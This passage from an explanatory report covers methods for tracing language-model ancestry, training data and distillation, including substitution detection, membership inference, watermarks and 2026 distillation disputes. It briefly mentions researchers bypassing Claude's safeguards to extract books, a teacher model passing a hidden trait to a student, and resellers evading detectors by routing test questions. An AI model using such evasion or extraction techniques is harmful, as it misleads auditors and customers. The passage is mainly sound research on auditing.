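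Qiu and colleagues tested 455 models with up to 3 billion weights, using parents declared on Hugging Face as the correct answers. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set the method returned included both in 96% of tests and contained 2.1 models on average. When no candidate was an ancestor, the first p-value averaged above 0.85. It would average about 0.5 if unrelated models were equally distant, and close to zero if they differed as much as the Pythia controls. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the sets were so small, and their accuracy is an experimental result that might not carry over to other models.

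Qiu and colleagues also suggest using this p-value as a "non-infringement score". This would be risky because a high p-value only means that no candidate stood out. A derivative could get a high score if its parent wasn't among the candidates.

### Testing for the order of the training data

Kuditipudi and colleagues avoid the problem of shared data by testing for the order of a base model's training examples. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than older ones, and some of this difference survives fine-tuning. A descendant of Base should therefore assign slightly higher probabilities to text that came late in Base's training.

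To run the test, the investigator takes a random sample of Base's training examples and calculates the log-probability the suspect model assigns to each one. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so the investigator subtracts the log-probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to the same example. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation between these differences and the order of the examples in Base's training.

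Suppose the sample has five documents, numbered in the order Base saw them, and the suspect's differences rank them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 from lowest to highest. The squared gaps between the two rankings add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(5 × 24) = 0.8. Of the 120 possible orders, eight give a correlation at least that high, so the p-value is 8/120, or 6.7%.

Real correlations are much weaker, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs far more examples. A correlation of 0.02 would not be statistically significant in a sample of 100, but with 100,000 examples its p-value is about 10⁻¹⁰.

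The p-value is valid for the same reason as in the test that shuffles hidden units, provided Base's developer shuffled the training data at random, as is common. An independent suspect model's scores are then equally likely to line up with any order of the data, even if its developer trained on the same documents in a separately shuffled order.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models with 1 to 12 billion weights, each derived from Pythia or OLMo, another openly documented family. They report p-values of at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases, although their detailed results show seven above that level. At a threshold of 1%, the test would have missed three small models, which their developers had fine-tuned so heavily that they had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

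The test also revealed an apparent error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, which says the model was trained on the deduplicated data. The test gave a p-value of 0.91 for the order of that data and about 10⁻⁶⁰ for the order of the original data, so the model was probably mislabelled.

Unlike the weight tests, this test can indicate which of two models derives from the other. If Med's developer recorded the shuffled order of the medical texts, Med's predictions should correlate with that order. Base's predictions should not, because its training ended before anyone shuffled those texts. Code, Med's sibling, should show no correlation either.

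Two models can share a training order without one descending from the other. The Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights were trained separately, yet all correlated with the same order. A low p-value shows that the suspect model depends on a particular shuffle of the training data, but the investigator still has to establish which models used that shuffle.

The main obstacle to the test is that few developers disclose their training data, let alone its order. A developer can run the test privately, but outsiders then have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the order of just one part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

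The test also works best with a reference model trained on almost the same data in a different order. For one Pythia model and 20 million tokens of text, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹ with such a reference, 0.008 with Llama 3 as the reference, and 0.21 with no reference.

Ideally, the suspect model's interface would report the probability of each token in the sample. If it returns only text, the investigator can give the model the start of a training example and count how often it continues with the right token. Even with one attempt per example, this test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for OLMo-7B, but it took 3 million examples. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a full test through a commercial interface would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. That is affordable, but a provider might well notice or block millions of queries.

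### Checking which model is answering

All of these tests depend on the same model answering every prompt. Resellers offer cheap access to well-known models, and some may secretly pass requests to a cheaper model. An investigator testing such a service could correctly trace the cheaper model's origins but attribute them to the advertised model.

Tian studied a reseller that uses the genuine model for the first four turns of an eight-turn conversation and a substitute for the last four. Customers' software resends the whole conversation with each new message, so the last four turns contain 79% of the input tokens. Switching after the fourth turn would save the reseller 52–61% of the cost.

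A substitute model is harder to recognise when it takes over partway through a conversation. A classifier that identifies models by their writing, set to flag about 5% of genuine replies, detected DeepSeek posing as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet in 97% of cases when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but in only 72% after a switch. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company, detection fell from 87% to 54%. The substitutes were imitating the style of the earlier turns. When Tian rewrote those turns in the style of a third model, the substitute's replies moved towards that model's style instead.

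Other tests make the opposite error and flag honest providers. One type asks for a random number, because models have strong and distinctive preferences, but these change over a long conversation. Google's Gemma-3-27B chose 3 as its random digit 94% of the time in new conversations, but after several turns it chose 7 in 77% of cases. With a threshold set on new conversations, the test flagged the genuine Gemma in every long session and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them. A standard statistical test for whether two sets of replies come from the same model wrongly rejected each of the nine genuine models in at least 55% of repetitions.

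Both problems arise because the investigator compares a reply from the middle of a conversation with replies from new ones. Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the same conversation history to the official service several times and compares the reseller's reply with the results. A classifier scores how much each reply resembles the named model's writing. With *m* official replies, the p-value for one turn is

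*u* = (*k* + *V*)/(*m* + 1),

where *k* is the number of official replies that score lower than the reseller's and *V* is a random number between 0 and 1. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any rank, so *u* is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

With four official replies, an honest reseller's reply ranks last one time in five by chance. A single turn can therefore detect at most 25% of substitutes at the 5% significance level. Fisher's method combines the results of several turns. After four turns, LINEUP flagged nine of 160 honest sessions (5.6%) and detected 81% of substitutes across six pairs of models. An audit used 16 official replies, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

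The false-alarm rate depends on using the same settings and collecting the official replies at about the same time. In an earlier run with a gap of two to four days, the test rejected three of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. A reseller that knows the scoring method can generate several replies and send the most convincing one. In experiments with open models, choosing the best of eight replies reduced detection from 90% to 78%.

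LINEUP has the advantage of using ordinary conversation, because a reseller could detect common test questions and send those to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute. A simple classifier recognised 98% of such questions. *READER* (2026) also works from records of ordinary use to establish a model's origin.

Resellers can also mix models by sending only some requests to the substitute. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) simulated this and tried to detect it with tests of factual accuracy. The tests always detected Haiku or GLM when either supplied at least a quarter of the answers. When Luna supplied a quarter of the answers sold as Astra's, the tests detected it in only 4% of simulations. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the questions using the same answers that went into the simulations.

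An honest provider may run the right model in an unusual way, such as with different software or less precise weights. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that a comparison with a single reference installation can wrongly flag this as substitution. It requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider in its evaluation, which is stricter than requiring an average of 10%. Its test needs the named model's weights, so it can't be used to check closed models such as Sonnet.

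| Method | Access needed | Error guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement compared with controls (Nikolić and colleagues) | Next tokens from the suspect, the candidate and the controls | Limits errors about which model agrees more, but not false links | Shared training data and differences in prompt format |
| Multiple-choice answers (Zhang and colleagues) | Text from the suspect and token scores from the candidate | None, only measured error rates | A developer can retrain the model on public questions |
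| Model Provenance Set (Qiu and colleagues) | Next tokens from the suspect and every candidate | With enough prompts, includes the closest candidates with a chosen probability | The closest candidate may not be an ancestor |
| Training-order test (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | Token probabilities or many replies from the suspect, and the base model's training order | Valid p-value if the developer shuffled the data | Developers seldom disclose the training order |
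| LINEUP (Tian) | Replies from the interface and from the official service | Known false-alarm rate if settings and timing match | Needs several turns, and tests a model's identity, not its ancestry |

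## Tracing training data and teacher models

Datasets and teacher models shape a model without passing on any weights, so comparing weights can't reveal them. The test for training order works only if someone kept a record of that order. An investigator has to rely on what the model has memorized, the developer's records, or the records of whoever supplied the text.

### Four tests for a dataset

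Researchers have proposed four kinds of test for whether a developer trained a model on particular data, such as a publisher's articles. Each kind has its own null hypothesis.

| Test | What the investigator measures | Null hypothesis | Is the false-positive rate known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | How predictable the model finds one text | The model never saw this text | Only to someone who can train comparison models without the text |
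| Dataset inference | Whether a collection is more predictable than similar unpublished texts | The model saw neither collection, so their scores have the same distribution | Yes, if chance decided which texts were published |
| Planted markers | Whether a published random marker is more predictable than unpublished ones | The model never saw the published marker | Yes, exactly |
| Verbatim extraction | Whether the model continues a passage word for word | The model never saw the passage | Not exactly, but it is negligible for long, unusual passages |

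The simplest membership score is the average log-probability that the model gives to the text's tokens. Training on a text raises this score, but predictable text can score high without it. A model may give a score of −1 to a legal disclaimer it was never trained on, because its training data included hundreds of similar ones. An odd poem might score −3.2 before the model is trained on it and −3.0 afterwards. Any threshold low enough to flag the poem as training data would also wrongly flag the disclaimer. Researchers try to correct for this by subtracting another model's score, as in the training-order test, or by using only the least likely tokens, since a text the model wasn't trained on usually contains a few words with very low probability.

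These corrections don't help much. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tried several scores on the Pythia models and found that most barely beat guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gave the method much better conditions by training many reference models, some with each text and some without, to see how the text changed the score. In practical settings, the test still had less than a 70% chance of ranking a text from the training data above one that wasn't in it. Many verdicts on single texts were no more stable than a coin toss when the researchers repeated the training with different random choices.

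### The missing comparison

To prove that a developer trained a model on its articles, a publisher has to show that its test would rarely flag a model trained without them. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an outsider can't show this. The right comparison is the same model trained without the articles, but nobody outside the developer can train that model, and even the developer would rarely pay to do so.

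Many researchers have instead compared the suspect texts with texts that can't have been in the model's training data, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles mention newer people and events, so they may be harder for the model to predict for that reason alone. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed that simple classifiers that didn't use the model separated the two groups in the standard test collections better than the published membership tests did. The published tests could therefore have been detecting the age of a text rather than whether the model had trained on it.

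One response is to test a whole collection of texts against a better comparison group. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Maini, Jia and colleagues assume that the publisher has held back some texts of the same kind as the published ones. They calculate many membership scores for both groups, use half of the texts to learn which scores are informative, and run a statistical test on the other half. On the Pythia models, this method distinguished training data from held-out data with p-values below 0.1 and produced no false positives. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient, since one in ten comparisons using texts the model wasn't trained on would fall below it by chance.

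Pooling the texts helps because small differences add up. Suppose training shifts the average score by 0.05 standard deviations. With *n* texts in each group,

*z* = 0.05 × √(*n*/2).

With 1,000 texts per group, *z* is 1.1 and the p-value is about 0.13; with 10,000, *z* is 3.5 and the p-value is about 0.0002. But a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in writing style would produce the same p-values. A newspaper's unpublished drafts are a poor comparison group because they have usually had less editing than its articles. The p-value is trustworthy if the newspaper randomly chose which finished articles to hold back, but few publishers have done that.

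In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) try to create the missing held-out texts afterwards. They train a text generator to write them, then correct for the difference between human and generated writing. They report that the method identifies real training sets with high confidence and few false positives. The publisher would still have to persuade a sceptic that the correction was accurate, so the evidence is weaker than if the publisher had chosen the held-out texts at random beforehand.

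### Markers planted in advance

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept planted markers as sound evidence. The publisher generates 1,000 random strings, picks one at random to put in its articles, and keeps the other 999 secret. If the model was never trained on the published string, that string is equally likely to take any rank when all 1,000 are ordered by how well the model predicts them, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. The test uses the same reasoning as the shuffle test for weights and needs no assumptions about the rest of the training data.

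A model memorizes a marker only if it occurs often enough in the training data. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) looked for random-looking hashes in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, and could reliably detect those that occurred at least 90 times. Developers who remove duplicates or strange strings from their data would probably remove such markers too.

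Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) use less conspicuous markers in *STAMP Your Content*. They write several rephrasings of each document, each with a different hidden pattern in its choice of words, then publish one and keep the others private. They then test whether the model consistently assigns higher probability to the published versions. The method detected four test sets that appeared only once in the training data and made up less than 0.001% of its tokens. This is the most promising result for publishers who can mark articles before publishing them, but the method can't be applied to articles that are already online. It also requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return.

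### Text the model can recite

Verbatim extraction can trace training data without advance preparation. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that the models would reproduce the next 50 exactly. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1-70B had at least an even chance of doing so. A model that had never seen a passage but could guess each token correctly half the time, a generous assumption for fiction, would get all 50 right with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

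*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to commercial services. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the same book almost word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% and Grok 3 70.3%, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% before refusing to continue. Because GPT-4.1 may have memorized text it refused to output, its low figure isn't evidence that OpenAI left the book out of the training data. Most books can't be extracted this way even from large models, so the method misses most of what a developer used.

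Extracting a text from a model also doesn't show which copy the model learned from. A model could learn a famous passage from fan sites and reviews, or a whole book from a pirated copy on an ordinary web page, without its developer downloading Books3. The source can matter legally, but no test of a model shows whether its developer paid for a book. According to Jewitt and colleagues, a US court held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

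### What a developer can prove about its own data

A developer can keep a log of every batch of training data, but it can also edit the log afterwards. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way for someone else to check it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. It works roughly like this:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints and records the data it used between them. It hands over digests of all these files, so later changes would show.
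2. A verifier picks some stretches of the training run, repeats the training from the saved checkpoint, and sees whether it arrives close to the next one.
3. The verifier checks that each checkpoint finds the latest data slightly more predictable than older data, as it should if the developer really used that data at that point.

The second step, repeating the training, takes a lot of compute, so the verifier can repeat only a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer hid something in 10 of them. Repeating 50 stretches gives the verifier about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. Raising that chance to 95% would require repeating about 260 stretches, which would use more than a quarter of the original compute. Repeated training also doesn't reproduce the weights exactly on most hardware, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, and the effect of a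 small amount of hidden data might fall within that tolerance.

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it ran the training correctly without revealing the data. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million weights. Kimi K2.5 has about 100,000 times as many weights, and training it took many steps.

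These schemes suit a developer who wants to answer an accusation. *In the Wild West of AI* (Wright, 2026) reports that Buckmaster, a mathematics professor at New York University, questioned whether OpenAI had used his work in Codex, its coding tool, to train the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that it was "impossible" for his prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system. A verified record could confirm such a denial only if it covered the whole training run, because the data might otherwise have been used in a part that wasn't recorded.

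A verified log can also miss distillation, because it shows which text the developer used but not who wrote it. If a developer labels answers from Claude as human-written examples, the log will still pass every check.

### The EU's public summary

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers have to name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, ranked by how much content each supplied. Small companies have to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers also describe licensed data, data from users and synthetic data.

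The summary can confirm that a developer used a well-known dataset or crawled a major news site. It is much less useful to a small publisher, because a developer that crawled a million domains can leave 900,000 of them out. Even if the publisher's domain is listed, the summary doesn't show which pages the developer kept. It gives amounts only in broad bands, so 2 billion and 9 trillion tokens of text fall into the same band. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template properly, but it doesn't check each work in the data.

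Unlike Hugging Face's metadata, the template covers teacher models. A provider that generated synthetic data, or had someone generate it, is asked to name the general-purpose models it used if they are on the market. But a company can also buy a teacher model's outputs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime trained on transcripts of Claude conversations that it had bought from data vendors. A provider would presumably list such data under private datasets from third parties, where a general description is usually enough.

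### Detecting a teacher from the student's answers

Some definitions of derivation include distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers, and others don't, but the evidence for distillation is the same either way. Comparing the two models' weights can't provide that evidence, because a student doesn't inherit the order of its teacher's hidden units. The teacher's answers do affect the student's weights, but nobody has found a change in the weights that only one particular teacher could have caused.

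*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes a partial exception. A teacher model that had been given a preference for owls generated lists of numbers, and a student model trained on those lists developed the same preference. The preference transferred only when both models had started from the same base model or very similar ones. Rival companies mostly train their own base models, so the effect is unlikely to help settle accusations that one company trained its model on another's outputs.

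The student's writing is a more promising source of evidence. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and the differences persisted even after another model had rewritten or translated the text. Identifying which model wrote a text is easier than identifying that model's teacher, however. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues attempted the harder task in *Who Taught You That?* (2025), using students they had trained on known teachers. Shared phrases did not reliably identify the teacher, but recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, worked better.

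Both studies gave the classifier a closed list of candidate teachers, so it picks one of them even if the real teacher is not on the list. The false-positive rate is also unknown, as in membership inference, because measuring it would require the same student trained without the teacher's answers, which only the student's developer could produce.

A teacher's owner can solve this problem in advance by watermarking the answers. At each step, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two groups, and the teacher slightly favours one of them. A student trained on the answers picks up some of this preference. If the groups are equal in size, a model that never saw watermarked text should choose favoured tokens about half the time. Suppose a suspect chooses them in 5,200 of 10,000 distinct contexts. Then

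*z* = (0.52 − 0.50)/√(0.25/10,000) = 4,

and the p-value is about 0.00003. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, obtained p-values below 10⁻⁵ even when only 5% of a student's fine-tuning text carried a watermark. This is the strongest published method for showing that a student learned from a teacher's answers. It doesn't show how the developer got them.

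### Other reasons for a resemblance

Without a watermark, an investigator has to rule out several innocent explanations.

DeepSeek stated in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that it had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining, but that some of the web pages it crawled contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, and it could explain why some DeepSeek models introduce themselves as ChatGPT. But a company that had distilled ChatGPT might say the same thing, so the resemblance alone can't show whether DeepSeek did so.

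Developers also share datasets. Jewitt and colleagues traced The Pile, a public collection of text, through models to 2,139 applications. Some shared datasets consist of chatbot conversations, such as WildChat, which contains about a million conversations with ChatGPT that users agreed to make public. Developers who train on WildChat are training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, even if they never queried those models themselves.

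Similar post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can have the same effect. If two companies hire the same contractors to write examples, or reward the same qualities in answers, their models may sound alike. A company may also have permission to distil. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that OpenAI sells distillation tools to business customers and that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop Olmo 3, an open model.

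Anthropic's September report alleges that Moonshot silently passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's, and that DeepSeek did something similar for selected users of coding software. If so, an investigator who queried Kimi could have found its answers nearly identical to Claude's because Claude was writing them. Running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model avoids this problem.

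### Anthropic's evidence

An accusation of distillation can involve four separate claims: that someone sent the queries, that the accused company was behind them, that the company trained a model on the answers, and that it released this model under a particular name. The amount of evidence for each claim varies widely in the 2026 accusations.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual. Anthropic linked the accounts to each other by shared payment methods, synchronised timing and repeated prompts. It linked them to the companies by internet addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public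 profiles of senior staff.

This is direct evidence about who sent the queries, and Anthropic is well placed to have it. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic published its conclusions and not the logs. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used the findings to argue for export controls.

The evidence about training was weaker. Anthropic inferred the purpose from the volume and content of the prompts, some of which asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, cautions that the common methods for collecting reasoning also have benign uses. The case against MiniMax was the most specific. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, matched the timing to MiniMax's product plans, and saw nearly half the traffic move to a new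 Claude model within 24 hours of its launch. Benchmarking a rival would hardly require 13 million exchanges, so training is the more likely explanation. But Anthropic did not report testing any of the three companies' models for Claude's influence.

Such a test might have missed it anyway, because DeepSeek's prompts included requests to grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude the source of rewards in reinforcement learning. A model trained on Claude's grades does not imitate Claude's sentences, so it might not write like Claude.

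The September report covers seven companies and far more traffic.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
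| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | – | – |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count | – | – |

Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in one ten-day period, but an exchange isn't the same as a training example. Anthropic describes most of these exchanges as cleaning up text Zhipu had already collected.

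The September report makes stronger claims about training. It says Alibaba distilled Claude into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, and describes how Alibaba converted the saved transcripts into fine-tuning data. It also alleges that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If that is right, Anthropic's logs may contain parts of SenseTime's training records, which would be much better evidence than a pattern of queries. Anthropic did not publish any such records with the allegation, but an independent auditor could check whether they identify a dataset, a run and a finished model.

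### Accusations from the US government

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop Kimi K3. He didn't publish the information. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) quotes his post, which also described an internal platform for switching between routes of access. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said days earlier that the government could impose sanctions if proof of copying emerged.

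Anthropic's September report only partly supports Kratsios's claim about Moonshot and Fable. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of extracting Claude's reasoning for training, but says the requests Moonshot relayed went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different Claude model from Fable. The only extraction attempt on Fable that the report describes in detail was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. Anthropic may have left out what it knew about Moonshot and Fable, or the government may have had another source.

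The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the claim about K3 in a joint advisory in September. The advisory may rest on the same information as the earlier claim, so it shouldn't automatically count as a second piece of evidence. It also lists teachers for other models, and some of the entries can't be right as written. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, and R1's release to early 2025. But its list of teachers includes OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Neither could have been a teacher model for the original R1. They could have influenced later versions of V3, but then the stated period is wrong.

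The advisory's list of teacher models for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a permissive licence. Training on its answers would normally break no rule, so a model's presence on such a list doesn't necessarily mean that using it was a violation.

The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. A company could also put a secret watermark in those answers. Moonshot planned to make K3's weights free to download, so anyone with the watermark's key could then have tested the model on their own computers and calculated a p-value.

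### OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and JoyIn

OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts, starting in early July, to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. It calls the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", more careful wording than Anthropic's. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence. In an earlier memo to a House committee, quoted by Just Security, OpenAI had described DeepSeek staff collecting its models' outputs.

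On 28 October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) names the student models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), the allegations came largely from anonymous sources, with no public technical evidence. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reported that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented by 29 October.

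The dates leave just enough time for DeepSeek to have trained its model on Astra's answers. OpenAI released Astra in early September, and DeepSeek launched its model on 17 October, about six weeks later. That is enough time to fine-tune an existing model, but probably not to train a new one from scratch. The July queries that OpenAI described can't have reached the released Astra, so they are not evidence that Astra was the teacher.

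On 10 September Guo Renjie, chief executive of the Chinese robotics start-up JoyIn, accused OpenAI of distilling JoyIn's AI systems and copying its website design for the launch of GPT-6 Astra. He said JoyIn had begun filing a lawsuit. Wright calls this the first known case of a Chinese developer accusing an American company of distillation, but reports no technical evidence for the claim and no response from OpenAI. A similar website is not evidence of what data OpenAI trained on. If OpenAI did query JoyIn's model at scale, JoyIn should have server logs like those Anthropic relied on, and could show them to a court.

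How much an accuser has to prove depends on the complaint. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) argues that distillation might not infringe copyright, because it copies behaviour instead of code or weights and courts have denied copyright to works without a human author. A company that complains about fraudulent accounts or broken terms of service may need only its access logs. A claim that Kimi K3 descends from Fable also needs evidence of what Moonshot did with Fable's answers. Anthropic's access logs would contain that evidence only if Moonshot had used Claude to do the training work.

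## How disputed cases were decided

Most of the evidence for distillation is in private logs that outsiders can't check. But if the accusation is that weights were copied, and both models are free to download, anyone can repeat the measurement, and the argument is about how to interpret the result. In South Korea in January 2026, one accuser withdrew such a claim, and an accused company admitted that another was true. A similar dispute in China in July 2025 ended without a finding.

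Both Korean disputes arose from a government competition to build a domestic foundation model. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate some every six months until two remained. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*, each team had to design and pre-train its model from scratch instead of fine-tuning a foreign one. The model also had to be free of licensing problems with other companies' models. A team could therefore lose its place if there was evidence that its model derived from a foreign one.

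### Upstage and the 96.8% similarity

The start-up Upstage presented its entry, Solar Open 100B, on 30 December 2025. Two days later Ko Seok-hyeon, chief executive of a competitor, Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had copied and fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko's evidence, according to Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends…K-AI ecosystem verification draws attention*, was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalization weights. These weights are multipliers, and in most models nearly all of them are positive.

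That makes the figure almost meaningless. Suppose two unrelated lists each contain *d* numbers with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. Write the entries as *aᵢ* = *m* + *uᵢ* and *bᵢ* = *m* + *vᵢ*, where the *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* average zero and have nothing to do with each other. When the products *aᵢbᵢ* are added up, the terms containing *uᵢ* and *vᵢ* roughly cancel, leaving about *dm*². The squared length of each list is about *d*(*m*² + *s*²). The expected cosine is therefore

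cos ≈ *m*²/(*m*² + *s*²) = 1/(1 + (*s*/*m*)²).

If the spread is 18% of the mean, this gives 0.969, practically the figure Ko reported. The lists don't need the same mean, because only the ratio *s*/*m* matters.

For example, the lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.96. Subtracting the mean of 1 from every entry leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), whose cosine is zero. The cosine after subtracting the means is the Pearson correlation, which measures whether the two lists rise and fall in the same places.

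Ko's own company, Sionic AI, later published this correction. *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* shows the disputed pair alongside a known derivative and an independent model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE.

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |
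| Solar and Phi | Independent | 0.99 | 0.02 |

By cosine, GLM was closer to Phi than to Solar. If Ko had compared GLM with one unrelated model before posting, he would have seen that the score was unremarkable. (Sionic AI gives the original figure as 0.99, not 96.8%, but Phi reaches 0.99 too.)

Sionic AI also compared layers in different positions. If a derivative's layers are still in order, its layer 10 should match the parent's layer 10 far better than the parent's layer 30. The cosine averaged 0.950 for Solar and GLM layers with the same number and 0.940 for layers with different numbers. The correlations were 0.013 and 0.011, respectively.

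### What Upstage's records added

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation on 2 January at a public session for about 70 people from industry and government, which the company also streamed online. According to Digital Today, he presented training logs and checkpoints and made several arguments, some stronger than others.

Kim pointed out that the normalization weights make up only 0.0004% of the model, but that is still about 400,000 numbers, which is plenty for a comparison. If they had correlated with GLM's at 1.00, as INTELLECT-3's did, their small share would have been a weak defence. Kim's objection to the cosine was stronger, and Upstage's own reanalysis with the Pearson correlation supported it.

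He also said that Solar's tokenizer shared about 80,000 of its 196,000 entries, or 41%, with the other model's, whereas tokenizers from the same family usually overlap by more than 70%. The low overlap counts against a claim that Upstage had taken the tokenizer, but it is weak evidence about the weights, because a developer can replace the vocabulary and keep the rest of the model.

A correlation near zero removed Ko's evidence but didn't prove that Solar was independent. Sionic AI concludes that normalization weights can't settle the question and recommends methods that use more of the model. The evidence for independence came from the training records. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* that the ministry said it would accept a model as "from scratch" if its weights started out random and someone had verified the complete training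 log and checkpoints.

Upstage presented the records itself, and the press accounts do not describe anyone repeating part of the training to check them. That is weaker than the verification scheme Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed. But Upstage held the session the day after the accusation, which left little time to forge consistent logs and checkpoints for a model with 100 billion weights.

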